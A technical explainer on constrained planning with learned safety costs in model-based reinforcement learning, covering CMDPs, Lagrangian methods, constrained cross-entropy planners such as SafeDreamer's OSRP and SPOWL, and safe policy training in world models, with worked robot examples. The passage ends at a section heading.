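# Constrained planning with learned safety costs in model-based reinforcement learning

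## What does it mean to plan under a safety cost?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost for unsafe events such as collisions and limits the total cost the agent may incur. In the model-based version, the agent learns a model of its surroundings from experience and learns to predict both reward and cost. It then plans by searching the model's predictions for behaviour that earns high reward while keeping the cost under the limit. Much of the research concerns robots and vehicles, where a mistake can break the machine or hurt someone.

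### Agents, world models and two ways of planning

At each time step the environment is in some state. For a delivery robot, the state includes its speed, its position and the positions of everything it might hit. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number the designer has chosen to reflect progress on the task. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. When the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process. Many formulations also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1.

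A model-free agent uses its experience mainly to improve its estimates of how much reward each action brings in the long run. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) describes a model-based agent as alternating between two phases. In the learning phase, the agent fits a model to the transitions it has recorded, and in the planning phase, it uses that model to simulate experience. The agent repeatedly acts, stores what happened, refits the model, and plans with it.

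A robot with a camera sees pixels and never the full state, so its model usually works on a compressed description called the latent state. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model in which an encoder turns the history of observations and actions into a latent state. From that state and a proposed action, the model predicts a distribution over the next latent state, the reward and the safety cost. The paper also warns that a latent state can be good enough for the task but lack information needed for safety, because two histories can look the same for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one.

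An agent can use its world model in two ways. The first is online planning, also called decision-time planning, in which the agent searches over action sequences in the model at every decision. The standard form is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, the controller optimises a short sequence of future actions, applies only the first, and then optimises again from the resulting state (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Learning in Robotics*). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PlaNet and MuZero as notable agents that plan this way. PlaNet plans from images in a learned latent space, and MuZero runs a tree search inside a learned model.

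In background planning, the agent uses imagined rollouts to train a policy, which then acts quickly because it doesn't search. The Dreamer family of agents works this way. Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can keep the biases of the imagined experience even after the model is no longer in use. In the simple tabular versions that Alver and Precup studied, background planning performed better than decision-time planning, but modern versions of decision-time planning did as well as background planning or better.

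A learned model is uncertain for two reasons. Some of what happens is random, and more data will not remove that (aleatoric uncertainty). The rest comes from lack of data (epistemic uncertainty). Suppose the designer trains several models on the same records. At a doorway the robot has passed a thousand times, their predictions will agree on the odds that somebody walks out, even though nobody can predict the next passer-by. In a corridor the robot has never entered, their predictions will probably differ, and the size of the difference measures epistemic uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) formalizes this idea as a set of plausible models, which contains every model that stays within a fixed multiple of the estimated uncertainty from a central prediction at each state and action.

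### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical setting for safety in this field is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), for which researchers commonly cite a 1999 work by Eitan Altman. Each step now yields a reward r and a cost c. Write J_r(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π and J_c(π) for its expected total cost. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

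where d is the cost budget. Often c is 1 on a step with an unsafe event and 0 on every other step, so that without discounting J_c is the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode. With discounting the meaning shifts. At γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps into the episode counts for less than a hundredth of a collision at the start.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration and introduced the Safety Gym benchmark. It describes the cost threshold d as selected by humans; the mathematics does not determine how many collisions are acceptable.

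Suppose a robot makes the same delivery many times and can take either of two routes. The short route earns a reward of 10 at an expected cost of 5, and the long route earns 6 at a cost of 0. The budget is an average cost of 2 per trip. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected reward is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 5p. To stay within budget, p can be at most 0.4. Reward increases with p, so the best policy is p = 0.4, which earns 7.6 on average and uses the full budget. A robot that must always choose the same route can earn only 6, because always taking the short route would exceed the budget.

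Ordinary Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions don't require this kind of randomness, because there is always a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses a two-state example to show that both properties, determinism and optimality from every start, can fail under a constraint. An agent that starts in the left-hand state three quarters of the time must stay there with probability two thirds. If it starts there half the time or less, it never needs to stay, because its safe starts leave enough room under the constraint for the others. The post also concedes that randomised policies are hard to justify in practice. An engineer whose car sometimes takes the risky option at random will have trouble explaining an accident.

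### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

If we instead subtract a penalty for cost from the reward and run an ordinary algorithm, no fixed penalty makes the 40% policy the only optimal one. In the example, a penalty of 0.7 per unit of cost makes the short route worth 10 − 3.5 = 6.5, more than the 6 of the long route, so the robot always takes the short route and incurs an expected cost of 5. A penalty of 0.9 makes the short route worth 5.5, so the robot never takes it. At exactly 0.8 the two routes tie, and every mixture is equally good, including always taking the same route.

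In larger problems the designer does not know where the tipping point lies. Ray and colleagues object to penalties first because nobody can check, before running the algorithm, which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small leaves the agent unsafe, and one that is too large may stop it from learning the task. They also object that a penalty that gives safe behaviour at the end of training does not enforce a limit during training. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. The agent may still choose to collide if it expects more than 100 in reward elsewhere.

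Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) go further in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* and describe a task that no fixed weighting can reliably solve. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. It can do this by choosing with equal probability between the two available moves at every point. Yet no weighted sum of the three rewards guarantees that an agent will learn this policy because, as in the two-route example, the weights that make it optimal also make wrong policies optimal.

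Another argument for keeping the objective separate from safety is that it helps prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by harmful means that the reward function failed to rule out. Separation helps only with harms that the cost function records, so Wendl and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it prevents reward hacking. Ray and colleagues discuss this as a criticism of their own proposal, since constraints may move the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere without solving it. They reply that people can supply data for learning cost functions just as they do for reward functions, and they conjecture that prohibitions probably transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, while a cost for striking a human applies to both.

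### The Lagrange multiplier

Most algorithms for CMDPs keep the convenience of a penalty but adjust its size automatically. They work with the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier, the price on cost. The policy maximises L and the multiplier minimises it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure as an alternation between a gradient step on the policy and a gradient step on λ. The second step amounts to replacing λ by λ + η(J_c − d), or by 0 if that is negative, where η is a step size. The price rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

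In the two-route example, the Lagrangian is L = 6 + 2λ + (4 − 5λ)p. The short route maximizes L when λ is below 0.8, and the long route does when λ is above 0.8. The matching multiplier is λ = 0.8, where L equals 7.6 for every p. This multiplier is also the extra reward, 0.8, that the robot can earn with one more unit of permitted cost.

The algorithm can find this multiplier by starting from λ = 0 with a step size of 0.1. The robot first takes the short route and exceeds the budget by 3, which raises λ to 0.3. After two more rounds on the short route, λ is 0.9. The long route is now better, so the robot takes it and comes in 2 under budget, which lowers λ to 0.7. From then on, λ moves back and forth around 0.8. Each round on the short route raises it by 0.3 and each round on the long route lowers it by 0.2, so it can stay near 0.8 only if the robot takes the short route in 40% of the rounds.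 The robot therefore reaches the right mixture over time, even though it follows a single route in each round.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under standard assumptions, including that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, the process meets the constraints in the long run and earns close to the best possible reward. This guarantee covers the whole process, so the designer cannot stop it and rely on the last policy. In the example, stopping at λ = 0.7 leaves a robot that takes the short route every time. The robot also exceeds the safety limit while learning, with a total safety cost of 15 over the first three rounds against a permitted 6. Bista notes that the multiplier is therefore hard to tune, because violations continue if it reacts slowly and the policy becomes too cautious if it reacts sharply.

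### What a limit on expected cost guarantees

The 40% policy satisfies its constraint even though the expected cost of every trip by the short route is 5, two and a half times the budget. The constraint applies to the average over trips, so the safe trips by the long route offset the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. An average is probably the right thing to limit for wear on a gearbox, but for injuries to pedestrians it is hard to see why safe trips should make dangerous ones acceptable.

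The average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across trips on the short route. An expected cost of 5 could mean five minor scrapes on every trip, or a disaster of cost 100 on one trip in twenty. The CMDP's limit on expected cost treats these cases the same, while other kinds of limit distinguish between them.

One alternative, a chance constraint, limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. A second limits tail risk, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) explains a CVaR constraint as a limit on the expected loss in the worst α% of cases, which can be used to cap portfolio losses or severe side effects of a treatment. The strictest alternative requires every state to satisfy a rule at every time step, with certainty. The table applies each kind of limit to the two-route robot,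 in both versions of the short route.

| Limit | Largest share of short trips if each costs exactly 5 | Largest share if 1 short trip in 20 costs 100 and the rest cost 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Probability of any unsafe event at most 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Average cost of the worst 10% of trips at most 2 | 4% | 4% |
| No unsafe event, ever | 0% | 0% |

A limit on the probability of violation is much stricter than the expected-cost limit when harm is frequent and mild, and far looser when harm is rare and severe, because a scrape and a disaster each count as one violation. A designer who worries about disasters needs the tail-risk limit or the absolute rule.

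These limits are related but not interchangeable. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven formulations and the links between them. One link is that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. If cost counts unsafe steps without discounting, an expected-cost budget of 0.05 guarantees a violation probability of at most 5%, while a budget of 1 or more guarantees nothing about it. The budget can also be stricter than the probability limit it guarantees. If every trip by the short route has five unsafe steps, a budget of 0.05 permits that route on only 1% of trips, while a direct 5% limit on the probability would permit it on 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that a suitable cost function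 can imply a probability limit, though the two formulations remain different problems.

Expected cost dominates the research mainly because it is convenient. Like expected reward, it is a sum over time steps, so the same algorithms can estimate and improve both, and the Lagrangian combines them into a single ordinary reward. The probability that something goes wrong at least once does not split into per-step terms in this way. Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work avoids solving chance constraints, which limit this probability, directly and relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues do train directly against a probability limit, using a model-free method that they tested on a humanoid robot and a small drone. There may be no policy that satisfies an absolute rule if disturbances have no upper bound, as with the Gaussian noise that Wendl and colleagues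 assume in their proofs. Brunke and colleagues rank safety in three levels, from guaranteed satisfaction to satisfaction with a set probability to encouragement, and place limits on expected cost in the lowest level.

### Three things to learn

So far the robot has known the cost of each route. A real agent has to learn these costs from data, and Brunke and colleagues note that the system's dynamics, objective and constraints may each be partly unknown at the start. To plan safely, the agent may have to learn the dynamics (what happens next), the immediate cost (whether a state or action is unsafe), and the long-run cost (how much cost will follow later).

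The dynamics model, the cost model and the planning horizon can each be wrong while the other two are right. Suppose a robot's cost model correctly treats hitting a glass door as unsafe, but the robot has never driven on a wet floor. Its dynamics model predicts that it will stop half a metre short of the door, when it will actually slide into it. Another robot predicts its own motion perfectly, but its cost model assigns a cost of 0 to hitting the door because its training data contained no glass. A third robot has both models right but plans only 15 steps ahead, so every plan it considers has a predicted cost of 0 even though it is moving too fast to brake for an obstacle 20 steps away. Agents often handle this last case with a safety critic, a learned estimate of the cost beyond the planning horizon, which can also be wrong.

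An agent can tolerate less error in predicted cost than in predicted reward. To choose between policies by reward alone, it needs a model that ranks them correctly, and Alver and Precup base their comparison of planning styles on models of that kind. To stay within a budget, the agent also needs predicted costs of the right size. Suppose the robot's model halves every cost, so that the short route appears to cost 2.5. The rankings don't change, but the robot computes that it can take the short route on 80% of trips. Its predicted cost is then exactly the budget of 2, while its true expected cost is 4. If the robot updates its multiplier from the costs it records on real trips, the multiplier will rise until the excess disappears. If it uses imagined trips instead, the constraint appears satisfied and nothing corrects the error.

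## How does a planner choose actions under a cost limit?

A cost budget covers a whole episode, but an online planner must choose each action using a model that predicts only a few steps ahead. Its designer therefore has to turn the episode budget into a test for short plans. Planners differ mainly in this test and in what they do when no plan passes it.

In model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model, the planner considers sequences of H actions from the current state s_0, where H is the planning horizon. The dynamics model f predicts the states that would follow, and the reward and cost models score them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, use a strict version of the problem:

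maximise r(s_1) + γ r(s_2) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_H)

subject to s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t) and c(s_(t+1)) = 0 at every step.

Replanning at every time step corrects small prediction errors, because each new plan starts from where the robot actually is. Replanning doesn't help if the model fails to predict a danger until the robot can no longer avoid it.

When f and c are learned, no formula gives the best sequence, and there are too many sequences to try them all. For a robot that steers and accelerates, a 15-step plan contains 30 numbers, and trying ten values of each would mean simulating 10^30 trips. Most planners therefore evaluate only a sample of the possible sequences.

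### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method (CEM) is a standard way to sample plans. It works in rounds:

1. Start with a Gaussian distribution over action sequences, which has a mean and a standard deviation for every action at every step.
2. Draw a few hundred sequences from the distribution.
3. Roll each sequence forward in the world model and compute its score.
4. Keep the few sequences with the best scores, known as the elites.
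5. Set the mean and standard deviation to those of the elites, and go back to step 2.

*Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) gives typical settings for one of its robot tasks. The planner draws 300 sequences per round, keeps 10 elites and runs 15 rounds, so it simulates 4,500 sequences before each action. At the next time step, a planner can save computation by starting from its previous mean, shifted by one step, as Younger (2026) does in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a close relative of CEM, gives sequences with better scores more weight when it computes the new mean.

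Planning papers often use "cost" for whatever the planner minimises, even when it has nothing to do with safety. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), for example, the basic cost is the distance between a predicted latent state and the latent state of a goal image. Plain CEM ranks plans by a single score, so a designer has to subtract a penalty from the reward to make the planner account for a safety cost.

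### Ranking by cost, then by reward

Even a very large penalty can steer CEM into an obstacle. Suppose a crate blocks every heading within 15 degrees of straight ahead, and the goal lies behind it. Only two of the sampled headings avoid the crate, at 20 and 24 degrees. The planner keeps four elites. The penalty ranks the two safe headings first, but the planner fills the other two places with the best unsafe ones, say 0 and 2 degrees. The new mean is 11.5 degrees, and most samples in the next round hit the crate. If the planner had discarded the unsafe headings before refitting, the mean would have been 22 degrees. Liu and colleagues give this argument in general form to explain why a filter works better than a penalty near danger.

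Simply filtering out unsafe samples leaves nothing to refit to when every sample is unsafe. Wen and Topcu (2018) solved this in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by ranking samples in two stages. If fewer than k samples are within the cost limit, where k is the number of elites, the method keeps the k samples with the lowest cost, whatever their reward. Otherwise, it keeps the k samples with the highest reward among those within the limit. The search therefore moves first towards safety and then towards reward among safe options, without needing a penalty weight.

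Wen and Topcu used this rule in the constrained cross-entropy method, which searches for policies. Each sample was a complete policy, which they tested in a simulator without a learned model. In their experiments, a simulated robot made 30-step trips in a space with a goal region and a bad region, under four combinations of objective and constraint. The method found policies that met the constraint every time. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a gradient-based method, needed far more samples or settled on a policy that broke the constraint. In one experiment, both methods started with a policy that met the constraint but soon moved to policies that broke it. The constrained cross-entropy method quickly returned to safe policies, while CPO progressed much as if it had started from an unsafe one. Although the rule gives priority to safety when ranking samples, the method still has to test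 unsafe policies.

Wen and Topcu also prove that their method converges, possibly to a local optimum, if the number of samples grows from round to round and the size of the updates shrinks to zero. A planner that uses their ranking rule but runs six rounds of 500 samples inside a learned model meets neither condition, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### The robust cross-entropy method

Liu and colleagues applied the idea to action sequences in a learned model. Their agent starts without information about the dynamics or what is unsafe, and receives a cost of 1 whenever it breaks a constraint. It learns the dynamics with an ensemble of four or five neural networks, each trained on 80% of the data. It predicts cost with LightGBM, a classifier made of many small decision trees, which labels each predicted state safe or unsafe. Most recorded states are safe, and a classifier could be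 right nearly all the time by labelling everything safe, so the agent stores safe and unsafe states separately and limits the ratio between them in the training data.

The planner then scores each action sequence by two sums over its steps:

reward = sum of γ^t × (average over the ensemble of r at step t)

cost = sum of β^t × (maximum over the ensemble of c at step t)

Suppose four of five networks predict that the robot will clear a doorpost and the fifth predicts a collision. The average predicted cost at that step is 0.2, but the planner uses the maximum, 1, and treats the plan as unsafe. The planner takes the maximum separately at each step, so a plan's total cost can be higher than any single network predicts. If one network predicts a collision at step 3 and another predicts one at step 6, the plan's cost includes both.

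This caution covers only the robot's motion. A single classifier assigns the costs, so if it misses a danger, the predictions of all five networks get a cost of 0. Later work also applies worst-case planning to learned latent states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) plans from images with robust MPC, which requires a plan to satisfy its constraints for every model error within a given bound.

The planner of Liu and colleagues looks 8 steps ahead and samples 500 action sequences in each of about 8 rounds, with up to 12 elites per round. It sets the reward discount γ to 0.98 and the cost discount β to only 0.4. The constraint excludes every plan with a predicted violation, however late it comes, so β matters only when all the samples are unsafe. A collision on the first step then counts as 1 and a collision on the eighth as 0.4^7, or about 0.0016. With β this low, the planner prefers the plan whose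 first collision comes latest, even if that plan collides on every step afterwards, because this gives the robot the most time to find a better plan.

The method also switches to optimizing reward earlier than Wen and Topcu's does. It needs only one safe sample to switch, and if fewer than 12 are safe, it uses only those as elites. This keeps unsafe plans out of the average, but it can end the search early. If exactly one sample is safe, the refitted distribution has zero variance, which meets the paper's stopping condition, so the planner accepts that plan regardless of its reward.

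Liu and colleagues tested the planner in Safety Gym, where a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and fragile vases. The second level of each task has more obstacles than the first. The team compared the planner with two others that subtract a large penalty for cost. One uses CEM, and the other picks the best of 5,000 random sequences. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

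| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with penalty | Random search with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The robust planner had 69% to 93% fewer violations than CEM with a penalty, and earned slightly less reward. All three planners used the same learned models and sampled predicted trajectories in the same way, so the filter probably accounts for most of the reduction in violations. The experiment doesn't show how much the worst-case scoring contributed. It also doesn't fully isolate the filter's effect, because the penalised CEM planner discounted cost at 0.98 instead of 0.4.

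The data savings were large for 2020. On the easier point-robot task, the planners converged after about 10,000 steps, half of them random actions to collect initial data, while a model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier needed 4 million. That is 400 times as many steps, although the paper gives the factor as 40. Liu and colleagues gave the planners some help by replacing the benchmark's simulated lidar readings with the relative coordinates of nearby objects, which make the dynamics easier to learn.

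### From a 15-step plan to an episode budget

A planner can forbid every predicted violation when its cost model is a classifier that outputs 0 or 1. But a neural cost model usually outputs small positive numbers even in safe states, so the planner needs some tolerance. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji et al., 2023) derives that tolerance from a limit on the cost of each episode. Its agent builds on DreamerV3, and one version chooses actions by online safety-reward planning (OSRP).

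At each decision, OSRP encodes the latest observation into a latent state and runs six rounds of constrained CEM, each with 500 sequences of 15 actions. When the inputs are sensor readings and not images, it adds 25 sequences from a policy trained only for reward, which speeds up the search. Let J_H be the predicted cost of a plan over H steps, L the length of an episode and b the cost limit. A plan counts as safe if

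(J_H / H) × L < b.

The left-hand side is the total cost an episode would have if it continued at the plan's average rate. If too few plans meet the limit, the planner ranks all plans by this total and keeps the lowest. Otherwise, it ranks only the plans that meet the limit, by reward, including a learned estimate of the reward after the horizon.

With H = 15, L = 1000 and b = 2, and ignoring discounting and the repetition of each action for several steps, the formula multiplies a plan's total predicted cost by 1000/15, or about 67. A plan with one predicted collision therefore has a scaled cost of 67, and the planner rejects it. The planner also rejects a safe plan if the cost model wrongly predicts a cost of 0.003 at every step, because the scaled cost is then 3. To pass, a plan's total predicted cost must be below 0.03, an average of 0.002 per step.

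So a limit of 2 doesn't let the planner choose even one certain collision per episode. A plan with one also fails under the usual limit on these benchmarks, which is 25. In practice, b sets how much noise, or how small a predicted chance of collision, the planner tolerates. The formula treats the next 15 steps as typical of the whole episode, although a robot is usually in danger only briefly. The delivery robot that could take the short route on 40% of its trips without exceeding its limit would never take it under this test if the model predicted a collision on the way, so it would earn 6 per trip instead of 7.6.

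OSRP's threshold doesn't depend on how much cost the robot has already incurred. That may suit a designer who wants almost no violations, but one who wants the robot to use its budget needs a test that tracks the cost incurred so far. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a new threshold for each action, based on the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. If the threshold were just the remaining budget divided by the remaining time, a robot with 15 units of budget and 400 steps left could accept a cost of 0.0375 per step, and a robot with no budget left could accept none.

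The example also shows why Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero for tasks with camera images. With a limit of zero, any small positive output from the cost model would disqualify every plan, so the planner would always rank plans by cost and never consider reward. They report that planning then becomes too conservative to converge, whereas a limit of 2 led to nearly zero actual cost. They did use zero in tasks with sensor readings, because there they calculate cost from the reconstructed readings instead of using the cost model. The right limit therefore depends on the cost model's error. A limit of 2 works if the model outputs 0.0019 in safe states, but the planner rejects every plan if that output rises to 0.0021.

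After the sixth round, OSRP draws a new sequence from the final distribution and executes its first action without testing that sequence. This is usually harmless if the elites are close together, but if half of them pass the crate on the left and half on the right, their mean runs into it. The CEM and MPPI planners that Younger tested execute the mean only if its own rollout passes the safety test, and otherwise use the best sampled sequence.

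### Costs beyond the horizon

OSRP's test covers only the next 15 decisions, so a robot can pass it while moving too fast to brake for a more distant obstacle. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may fail when it needs to detect a hazard beyond its horizon.

A longer horizon would help, but it takes more computation, prediction errors accumulate, and safe samples become rare. If each randomly chosen step has a 90% chance of being safe, independently of the others, 500 random plans include about 103 safe ones at 15 steps, 21 at 30 steps and one at 60 steps. Still, Younger found that planners were safer with horizons of 20 and 30 steps than with 10, although each horizon used its own world model, so part of the difference may come from the models. His convex planner, discussed below, took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds per action at 10 steps and 2.2 to 3.6 seconds at the longer horizons,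 which is too slow for most moving robots.

The alternative is to keep the horizon short and estimate what comes after it. In the variant called OSRP-Lag, Huang and colleagues add a safety critic, V_c, for this purpose. The planner estimates a plan's long-run cost by working backwards from its last state:

C_t = c(s_t) + γ × [(1 − w) × V_c(s_(t+1)) + w × C_(t+1)]

At the last state, C equals the critic's estimate, V_c. With w = 1, C is the sum of the predicted costs up to the horizon plus the critic's estimate of all later costs, while with w = 0 it includes only the first predicted cost plus the critic's estimate of the rest. The agent uses w = 0.95, so C depends mostly on the world model's predictions within the horizon.

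OSRP-Lag then ranks the safe plans by reward minus λ times this long-run cost, where λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The agent uses the recorded cost of each real episode to adjust λ with a PID rule, a standard control-engineering method that responds to the current excess over the limit, the running total of that excess, and the latest rise in cost.

The critic can lower a plan's rank but can't rule the plan out, because the safety test still uses the predicted cost of the 15 steps. Suppose two plans pass the test. Plan A has an estimated reward of 8 and a long-run cost of 20, and plan B has a reward of 6.5 and a cost of 0. OSRP chooses A. With λ = 0.1, the highest value that the published settings allow, A scores 6 and OSRP-Lag chooses B. But if A's long-run cost were 10, A would score 7 and OSRP-Lag would choose it, even though it is expected to incur 10 units of cost after the horizon. Huang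 and colleagues found OSRP-Lag more conservative than OSRP on a task with more obstacles.

Short plans can also miss clever behaviour. In a box-pushing task, the robot does best by wedging its head into a gap in the box and pushing. A policy trained in imagination learned to do this, but both online planners struggled to find it, perhaps because they considered too few plans and those plans were too short.

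### Thresholds from the current policy

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, argue that no fixed threshold suits an agent that is still learning. They tried constrained CEM with 3-step plans and two ways of estimating cost, one of which adds up the predicted costs within the plan. With that estimate, a limit of 1 per plan permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode. Thresholds low enough to keep the robot safe greatly reduced its reward.

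The other way adds a safety critic's estimate of later cost. Early in training the policy is unsafe, so the critic predicts a high future cost whatever the agent does next. With a low threshold, the planner rejects nearly every action, and the agent hardly learns until the estimates drop below the threshold. A higher threshold lets the agent learn sooner, but violations rise steeply.

The SPOWL agent compares candidate plans with a safe policy, which it trains alongside the world model using a Lagrangian method that aims for an expected cost of at most 0.1. At each decision, the planner imagines several action sequences from this policy and uses their average estimated reward and cost as thresholds. A sampled plan stays in the search only if its reward is at least as high as the policy's average and its cost is no higher. From the plans that qualify, the planner takes those with the highest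 reward as elites. If none qualify, it uses the policy's own sequences.

SPOWL rejects any plan with a lower estimated reward or a higher estimated cost than its policy's average. Suppose the policy's sequences average a reward of 12 and a cost of 0.5. A plan with a reward of 13 and a cost of 0.4 qualifies. A plan with a reward of 15 and a cost of 0.7 fails because its cost is too high. A plan with a reward of 11 and a cost of 0.1 fails because its reward is too low, although many designers would prefer that plan.

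After the search, SPOWL compares the first action of the plan with the action the policy would take. It executes the plan only if the reward critic rates the plan's action at least as high and the safety critic predicts no more cost for it. Otherwise, the robot follows the policy. In Latyshev and colleagues' experiments, the planner supplied more than 60% of the actions. Using plans alone worked well for a simple robot whose dynamics are easy to learn, while the policy alone learned faster with a walking robot.

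A relative threshold can be only as strict as the policy it is based on. If the policy has an expected cost of 8 early in training, a plan with a cost of 7.9 qualifies. Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that violations may occur early in training. Both checks also depend on learned estimates, and a search through hundreds of plans tends to select those whose cost the models underestimate.

### When no sampled plan is safe

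When no sampled plan passes the test, Liu and colleagues' planner and OSRP use the plans with the lowest predicted cost, and SPOWL uses its policy. The cost limit is used only to score or filter the samples, as Younger points out, so these methods cannot distinguish between samples that missed a safe plan and a situation where no safe plan exists.

Younger tried a planner that uses the safety constraint to direct the search. The constraint comes from a network that estimates the distance to the nearest hazard. The planner replaces the learned dynamics and the constraint with linear approximations around the current plan, solves the resulting convex problem exactly, and repeats from the solution. If it converges to a plan that still violates the constraint, there is probably no safe plan nearby under the learned model.

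The better search made little difference to safety. In two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with models learned from recorded data, the convex planner broke a constraint in 21% of episodes. CEM and MPPI did so in 25% with the same computing time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The convex planner also needed a sampled plan to start from, and it failed in 58% of episodes without one.

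How the planners acted when no plan passed the safety test seems to matter more. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations came after it executed a plan that the model had predicted would break the constraint. A stricter test can make this more common. In the more crowded task, the convex planner failed in 37% of episodes with no required distance from hazards, and in 13% when Younger required 0.1 or 0.2 metres. At 0.5 metres it failed in 43%, because it often found no plan that kept that far away and had to act anyway. CEM and MPPI followed the same pattern.

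If a robot can stop, its lowest-cost plan may be to stay where it is. Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, built a navigation problem in which the robot must either leave its lane or cross a forbidden zone to reach the goal. Constrained CEM broke neither rule in 20 runs, but never reached the goal. Their method, TierCEM, applies the constraints as a series of filters in order of priority. If a filter would remove every remaining plan, TierCEM keeps the plans that passed the earlier filters and prefers those that break that filter's constraint least. When progress towards the goal had top priority, the robot reached the goal in all 20 runs under either ordering of the other two rules, and always broke only the lower-priority one.

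The stalled robot did what its constraints required, so whether it failed depends on what the designer wanted. A delivery robot should probably leave its lane to get around a fallen branch, but it should not drive through a group of children. If both actions have a cost of 1, a single cost limit does not distinguish between them. The designer can separate them with an order of priority, but has to supply it in advance. Stalling also requires a safe state in which the robot can stay still, as Roldan Sanchez and colleagues note, and a vehicle at speed may have none within reach.

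## How is a safe policy trained inside a learned world model?

In background planning, the agent trains a policy in advance, whereas online planners search before every action. The policy is usually a neural network that maps the current state directly to an action.

### A round of training in imagination

Most agents of this kind repeat the following steps:

1. Act in the real environment for an episode, and add the observations, actions, rewards and costs to a store of past experience (the replay buffer).
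2. Refit the world model to sequences from the replay buffer, and encode their observations as latent states.
3. Start an imagined rollout from each of those latent states. At every step the policy picks an action, and the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and the cost.
4. After about 15 steps, use two critics to estimate the reward and the cost that would follow.
5. Adjust the policy to earn more predicted reward at less predicted cost, and update the Lagrange multiplier.

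The agent usually runs steps 2 to 5 many times between real episodes. A 15-step rollout covers only a small part of a 1,000-step episode, but the rollouts start from stored states in every part of it, so together they cover the whole task. The robot can hit an imagined crate thousands of times without damage, although it normally has to hit a few real ones first to give the cost model examples.

If the world model is differentiable, the agent can calculate how a small change in steering now would alter the predicted cost several steps later. It then changes the policy in the direction that lowers that cost. The cross-entropy method doesn't use this information because it only compares the totals of sampled sequences.

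### Updating the price of cost

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the Lagrangian approach often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. Several agents use a variant called the augmented Lagrangian. One of them is LAMBDA, which As, Usmanova and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022). Let Δ = J_c − d be the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit. The multiplier follows the same rule as in the plain Lagrangian method,

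new λ = max(0, λ + μΔ),

where μ > 0 is a step size that slowly grows during training. The policy maximises J_r − Ψ, where the penalty Ψ is

λΔ + (μ/2)Δ² if λ + μΔ ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2μ) otherwise.

Suppose the cost limit is 25, λ starts at 0.1 and μ stays at 0.02. The policy's estimated cost is 60, which is 35 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.1 + 0.02 × 35 = 0.8. The higher λ brings the cost down to 40, which is still 15 over, so λ rises again, to 1.1. At the next update the cost is 15, which is 10 under the limit, and λ falls to 0.9. If the cost stays there, λ reaches zero after five more updates. Training then optimizes reward alone until the estimated cost exceeds the limit again.

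The squared term speeds up the response because Ψ grows with cost at a rate of λ + μΔ, which is the new multiplier. In the first update above, the penalty per unit of cost is therefore already 0.8. With the plain Lagrangian, it would still be 0.1 and would rise only in the next round.

### Why the price oscillates

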